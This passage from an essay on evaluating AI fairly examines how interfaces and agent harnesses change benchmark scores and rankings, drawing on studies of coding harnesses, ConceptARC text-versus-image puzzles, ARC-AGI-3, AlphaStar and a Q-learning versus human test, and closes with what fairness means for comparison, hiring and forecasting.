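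The remaining option is to average over interfaces. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, recommend something similar for language models, whose interface to a task is the harness. In one of the two designs they accept, a tester runs every model in each of several harnesses and reports how much the scores vary.

An average over harnesses needs weights, and these can decide the ranking. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran models twice in each of three coding harnesses. Two of the models solved this many of the 45 hardest tasks, on average:

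| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 |

With equal weights, the two models tie exactly, at 23.7 tasks. Moving any weight from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode puts DeepSeek ahead, and moving it the other way puts HY4 ahead. Some of these gaps are probably due to luck, but the weights would matter even if every number were exact. A tester could weight each harness by its number of users, but then a model's score would change whenever people switched harnesses.

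### People against a simple learning program

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted one test for any biological or artificial system, whatever its ability or speed. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version on people and a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness mention this version in their AIQ paper.

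The player moves among a few cells with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, move at the same time, and both keep repeating the same sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, so a player who moves at random has an expected reward of zero. The player sees every cell but has to work out which character is which. A test has seven exercises, each with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350 moves.

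The program received the contents of the cells as data, while people saw coloured squares on a screen. The researchers marked Good and Evil with neutral symbols, since a skull and crossbones would have shown people which one to avoid. They showed a positive reward as an upward arrow in a green circle so that people could interpret it easily.

Twenty PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department each took a different test, and the program took all twenty. On a scale from −1 to 1, the program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both scored lower when the characters' movements were more complex. The correlation between complexity and score was −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people.

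Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough. They don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought the scores failed to show the real difference between it and people. They suspected the weights, which favoured very simple patterns and left no room for rich interaction. They didn't think this class of environments was biased against people. Their 2012 paper adds that people couldn't apply what they learned in one exercise to the next, and that Q-learning could cope because there were so few situations to learn. With three cells, there are only 18 ways to place the player, Good and Evil if Good and Evil can't share a cell.

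The program was also better prepared than the people, an advantage that no change of interface would have removed. The researchers chose its two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in episodes of 10,000 steps. The people had 350 moves and no practice.

It is somewhat circular to reject a test because it disagrees with what everybody already believes. The belief is surely right here, since university staff are more intelligent than Q-learning. But someone comparing two unfamiliar robots would have no such belief to check the result against, and couldn't tell whether a surprising result came from the robot or from a bad interface.

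### Handicaps for game-playing programs

The same dispute has arisen publicly over video games. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players in private matches. It could observe the whole map at once, except the areas the game hides from players, while a person sees only the part on the screen. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map as a person would, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals, though a single match doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

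*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that critics objected especially to how efficiently AlphaStar controlled many units at once. Even with a limit on commands per minute, a program can waste fewer of them than a person who sometimes clicks in the wrong place.

OpenAI gave its program for the team game Dota 2 a roughly human reaction time of 200 milliseconds. Observers still saw it interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. It also received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight as numbers, while a person has to click on the units one by one. For soccer between robots and people, Peter Stone and his co-authors proposed that the robots shouldn't run much faster than people can and should communicate only by sounds that people can hear.

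Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of fairness:

| Kind | What both sides should share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Observations | A view of the whole map |
| Output | Actions, speed and precision | Faster reactions |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Practice in related games |
| Knowledge | Reference material | A table of chess openings |
| Compute | Computing power | Searching more moves ahead |
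| Psychological | Exposure to fear and fatigue | A program doesn't get tired |
| Common sense | Knowledge from outside the game | Knowing that coins are worth collecting |

When people compete, organisers set explicit rules for differences in input and output, such as weight classes, and treat other differences as skill. Someone who knows more openings or stays calmer is considered a better player, but the same advantages may seem unfair in a program. Input and output don't matter in every game. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and a camera and a robot arm would not have made AlphaGo a better player.

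Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a system equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experiences. That follows if every difference counts as unfair. But removing every difference would also remove whatever the contest was supposed to measure, so complete fairness isn't a useful goal.

### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

Language models can receive the same puzzle in more than one form, which makes it easy to measure the effect of the interface. A ConceptARC puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after some change, such as the removal of the top and bottom objects, and asks for the same change to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 of these puzzles as images and also as text, with a digit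 for each colour. The percentages solved were:

| Solver | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested | not tested |

OpenAI's o3 beat people by 4 points when given text but trailed them by 67 when given images. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the images, and running Python programs to process the image helped o3 considerably. The models also had to write their answers as rows of digits, even when the question was a picture, while people drew theirs with an editing tool.

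Beger and colleagues also asked the models for the rule behind each answer. In one text puzzle, Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. These numbers are arbitrary codes that don't appear in the picture, so the text breaks Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's condition by adding information. The extra information didn't help Gemini, which answered incorrectly. With images, a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea even though few of their answers were correct.

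Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates models' humanlike abstract reasoning when puzzles are presented as text and understates it when they are presented as images. A score like Υ rewards any rule that works, so the overstatement matters less for it, but the understatement matters for any score because a tester who used only images would have missed most of what these models could do.

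*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that, on similar puzzles, models were better at finding rules from images, with an average gain of 3.2%, but applied them more precisely in text. The best interface can therefore change between finding a rule and applying it.

In the newer ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the player has to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. Given the screen as a grid of 4,096 numbers, the model made 200 to 300 moves without finishing. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. It needed 12 when a description of the layout was added, and 6 when it could also write code. People need about 10 moves.

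For a completed level, the benchmark's score depends on the number of moves a person needs, h, and the number the agent makes, a:

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

With h = 10, the same model scores 0 with the numbers, between 0.17 and 0.69 with the image, and the maximum of 1.15 with the description and code. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact figures mean little, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

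On a harder level, the model ran out of moves when it had only screenshots. It finished in 6 moves once Banwait added a briefing that explained what each object did. But the game is meant to test whether a player can discover what the objects do. Unlike the image, which changes the form of the task, the briefing does part of the task for the model, as the ranked list of chess moves does.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark lets testers choose the form in which an agent receives its observations. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) mentions raw images, grids of symbols, summaries of objects and lists of changes as possibilities. However, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers exclude harnesses built specially for the benchmark from the official leaderboard. They put those results on a separate community leaderboard and warn against reading them as progress towards AGI.

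### Changing the harness

A harness determines the form of the question and, among other things, when an attempt ends. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as the pair of model and harness. A harness therefore plays roughly the same role for a language model as a body does for a controller.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often affects the result more than the model does. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a programming test with one harness and 55.4% with another. With the first harness, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points. On a smaller test, GPT-5 scored 46% with one harness and 12% with another.

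Most such comparisons come from single runs, though, and the same model in the same harness doesn't solve the same tasks every time. Liu and Han measured this variation by rerunning seven models in three harnesses with nothing changed. A rerun typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did a change of harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in one harness, 37 in another and 38 in the third. On a set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

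This is the better-controlled evidence, and it suggests that many reported gains of a few points are noise. It doesn't explain GPT-5's fall to 12%, however, and Liu and Han also found some large effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode didn't let the model continue when a reply hit the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

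Results from other kinds of work are just as uneven:

- In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in one harness and 69.8% in another, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point.
- In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers AI research tasks, three models kept the same order in all three harness settings, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035.
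- In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one Qwen model followed banking rules best of four models when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and worst when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The paper treats such changes of rank as a warning rather than a precise ordering.

How a harness affects a score depends on the model, so a tester can't correct for a poor harness by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

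### What fairness means for each purpose

To compare controllers, a tester should give them all the same interface, rerun each one, and then repeat the test with other interfaces. If one controller wins every time, as Q did with both arms in the first warehouse example, the weights given to the interfaces don't matter. If the order changes, publishing the whole grid of results is more honest than publishing an average. Each controller also needs a proper connection to the test, because a low score may reflect a poor connection rather than low ability. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

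An employer has no reason to make every applicant use the same interface. A deaf applicant can write, Hawking can use his speech equipment, and a program can read the data directly, because that is how each would do the job. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read a benchmark score as a property of the model, of the field's progress or of the deployed agent. They consider only the last reading well defined, and it is also the one an employer needs. Limiting a program to human speed would be pointless here, but cost matters, as it does in the paid benchmarks. Canaan and colleagues point out that replacing a person with a machine is impractical if the machine costs several times as much to run.

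The choice of harness then becomes an ordinary business decision. Liu and Han found that, for one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Suppose a cheap harness finishes 82% of tasks at $1 per attempt, and an expensive one finishes 84% at $3.50. The expensive harness is worth the extra $2.50 only if a finished task brings in more than $125. At $50 per finished task, the cheap harness earns an average of $40 per attempt after costs, and the expensive one earns $38.50.

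A forecast of how AI will affect the world should assume the interfaces that people are likely to build and can afford. Restricting AlphaStar to a camera would make such a forecast worse, because a company that used a similar program to manage a warehouse would let it see the whole warehouse. Canaan and colleagues similarly point out that speed and access to information may be unfair in a game but very desirable in practical work. For robots, the forecast also depends on the supply of bodies, since a controller that folds shirts perfectly won't change the laundry business until robots with good enough hands are cheap.

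A low score from a poor interface is a lower bound on a model's ability. o3 scored 5.6% on puzzles shown as images when it could already solve most of them as text, so a forecaster who saw only the image score might have concluded that such puzzles were years out of reach. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model work through a problem in steps. Researchers first added this through prompts, and OpenAI later built it into o1. A forecast based only on models without a good harness would have missed that improvement until o1 came out.
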